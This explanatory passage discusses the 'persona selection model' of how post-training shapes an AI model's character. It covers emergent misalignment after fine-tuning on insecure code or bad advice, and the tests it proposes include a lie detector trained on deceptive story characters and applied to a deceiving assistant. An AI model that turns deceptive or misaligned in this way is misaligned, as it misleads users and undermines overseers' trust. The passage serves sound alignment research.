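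Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing characters as long as that is the easier way to fit the data. Ordinary post-training rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show, and a base model can already portray such people. Reusing a character would help less with a task like running hundreds of factories from sensor readings, which has little in common with anything people do. They cite mixed evidence on whether pretrained models can learn new skills. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small pretrained models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch.

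Evidence against the persona selection model would have to be new aims or habits, because the model already allows a character to learn new skills. Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that the model remained as good a guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They accept that it could become much less useful.

The difference between selecting and building a character also blurs across model generations, because newer base models learn partly from the conversations of earlier assistants. Post-training can then select a character that post-training built in an earlier generation. Developers can also write the character into the pretraining data themselves, as Tice and colleagues showed with documents about well-behaved AI.

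### Explaining results after the fact

Someone who knows the outcome can choose likelihoods that produce it. Suppose, in the worked example, that careless and malicious programmers each write insecure code with probability 0.8. The probability of malice then rises only to about 0.18 after one example and can never exceed 0.20, however many follow, because carelessness explains the data equally well and was four times as likely at the start. If Betley and colleagues had found no emergent misalignment, a supporter could have said that most insecure code comes from people who mean no harm.

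The objection is weaker when the likelihoods are hard to dispute. Few writers today use nineteenth-century names for birds, so the persona selection model could hardly have predicted that training on those names would make a model sound more modern. The objection is stronger for the odd tastes in music, because a link to malice is easier to suggest after seeing the results than before.

### Tests that would separate the accounts

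Researchers could use Amram's method to determine the likelihoods before fine-tuning. They could have the base model score the training responses under descriptions of many characters, then use the scores to predict which traits will strengthen. The table lists this test and three others that follow from the competing views.

| Test | If training selects a character | If a rival account is right |
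|---|---|---|
| Score the training data under many descriptions, then fine-tune | The best-fitting descriptions predict which traits grow | Side effects of optimisation need not follow them |
| Train a detector on characters who lie in stories, then use it when the product deceives | The detector responds, because the Assistant is lying | It may miss deception that comes from switching characters |
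| Change the Assistant's preferences by fine-tuning, then repeat the coin-flip test | The outcomes follow the new preferences | Some preferences of the network itself stay the same |
| Compare checkpoints throughout a long reinforcement learning run | New habits still fit some character the base model can write | More and more habits fit none |

In a further test, Nadaf kept the amount of bad data fixed and spread it over more subjects. Bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount on one. By the main measure, training on four subjects together made misaligned answers more likely than the separate effects would suggest. But one comparison reversed when Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of good answers. In free responses, misaligned answers were not reliably more common than after training on a single subject.

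The last test in the table matters most for future models. It is also the hardest to do, because it needs the base model and regular checkpoints from a long training run on agent tasks. The OLMo 3 RL-Zero models would allow a small version of the test. They had no SFT, so new habits cannot come from SFT demonstrations, though the instruction data in mid-training could still have supplied part of the character.
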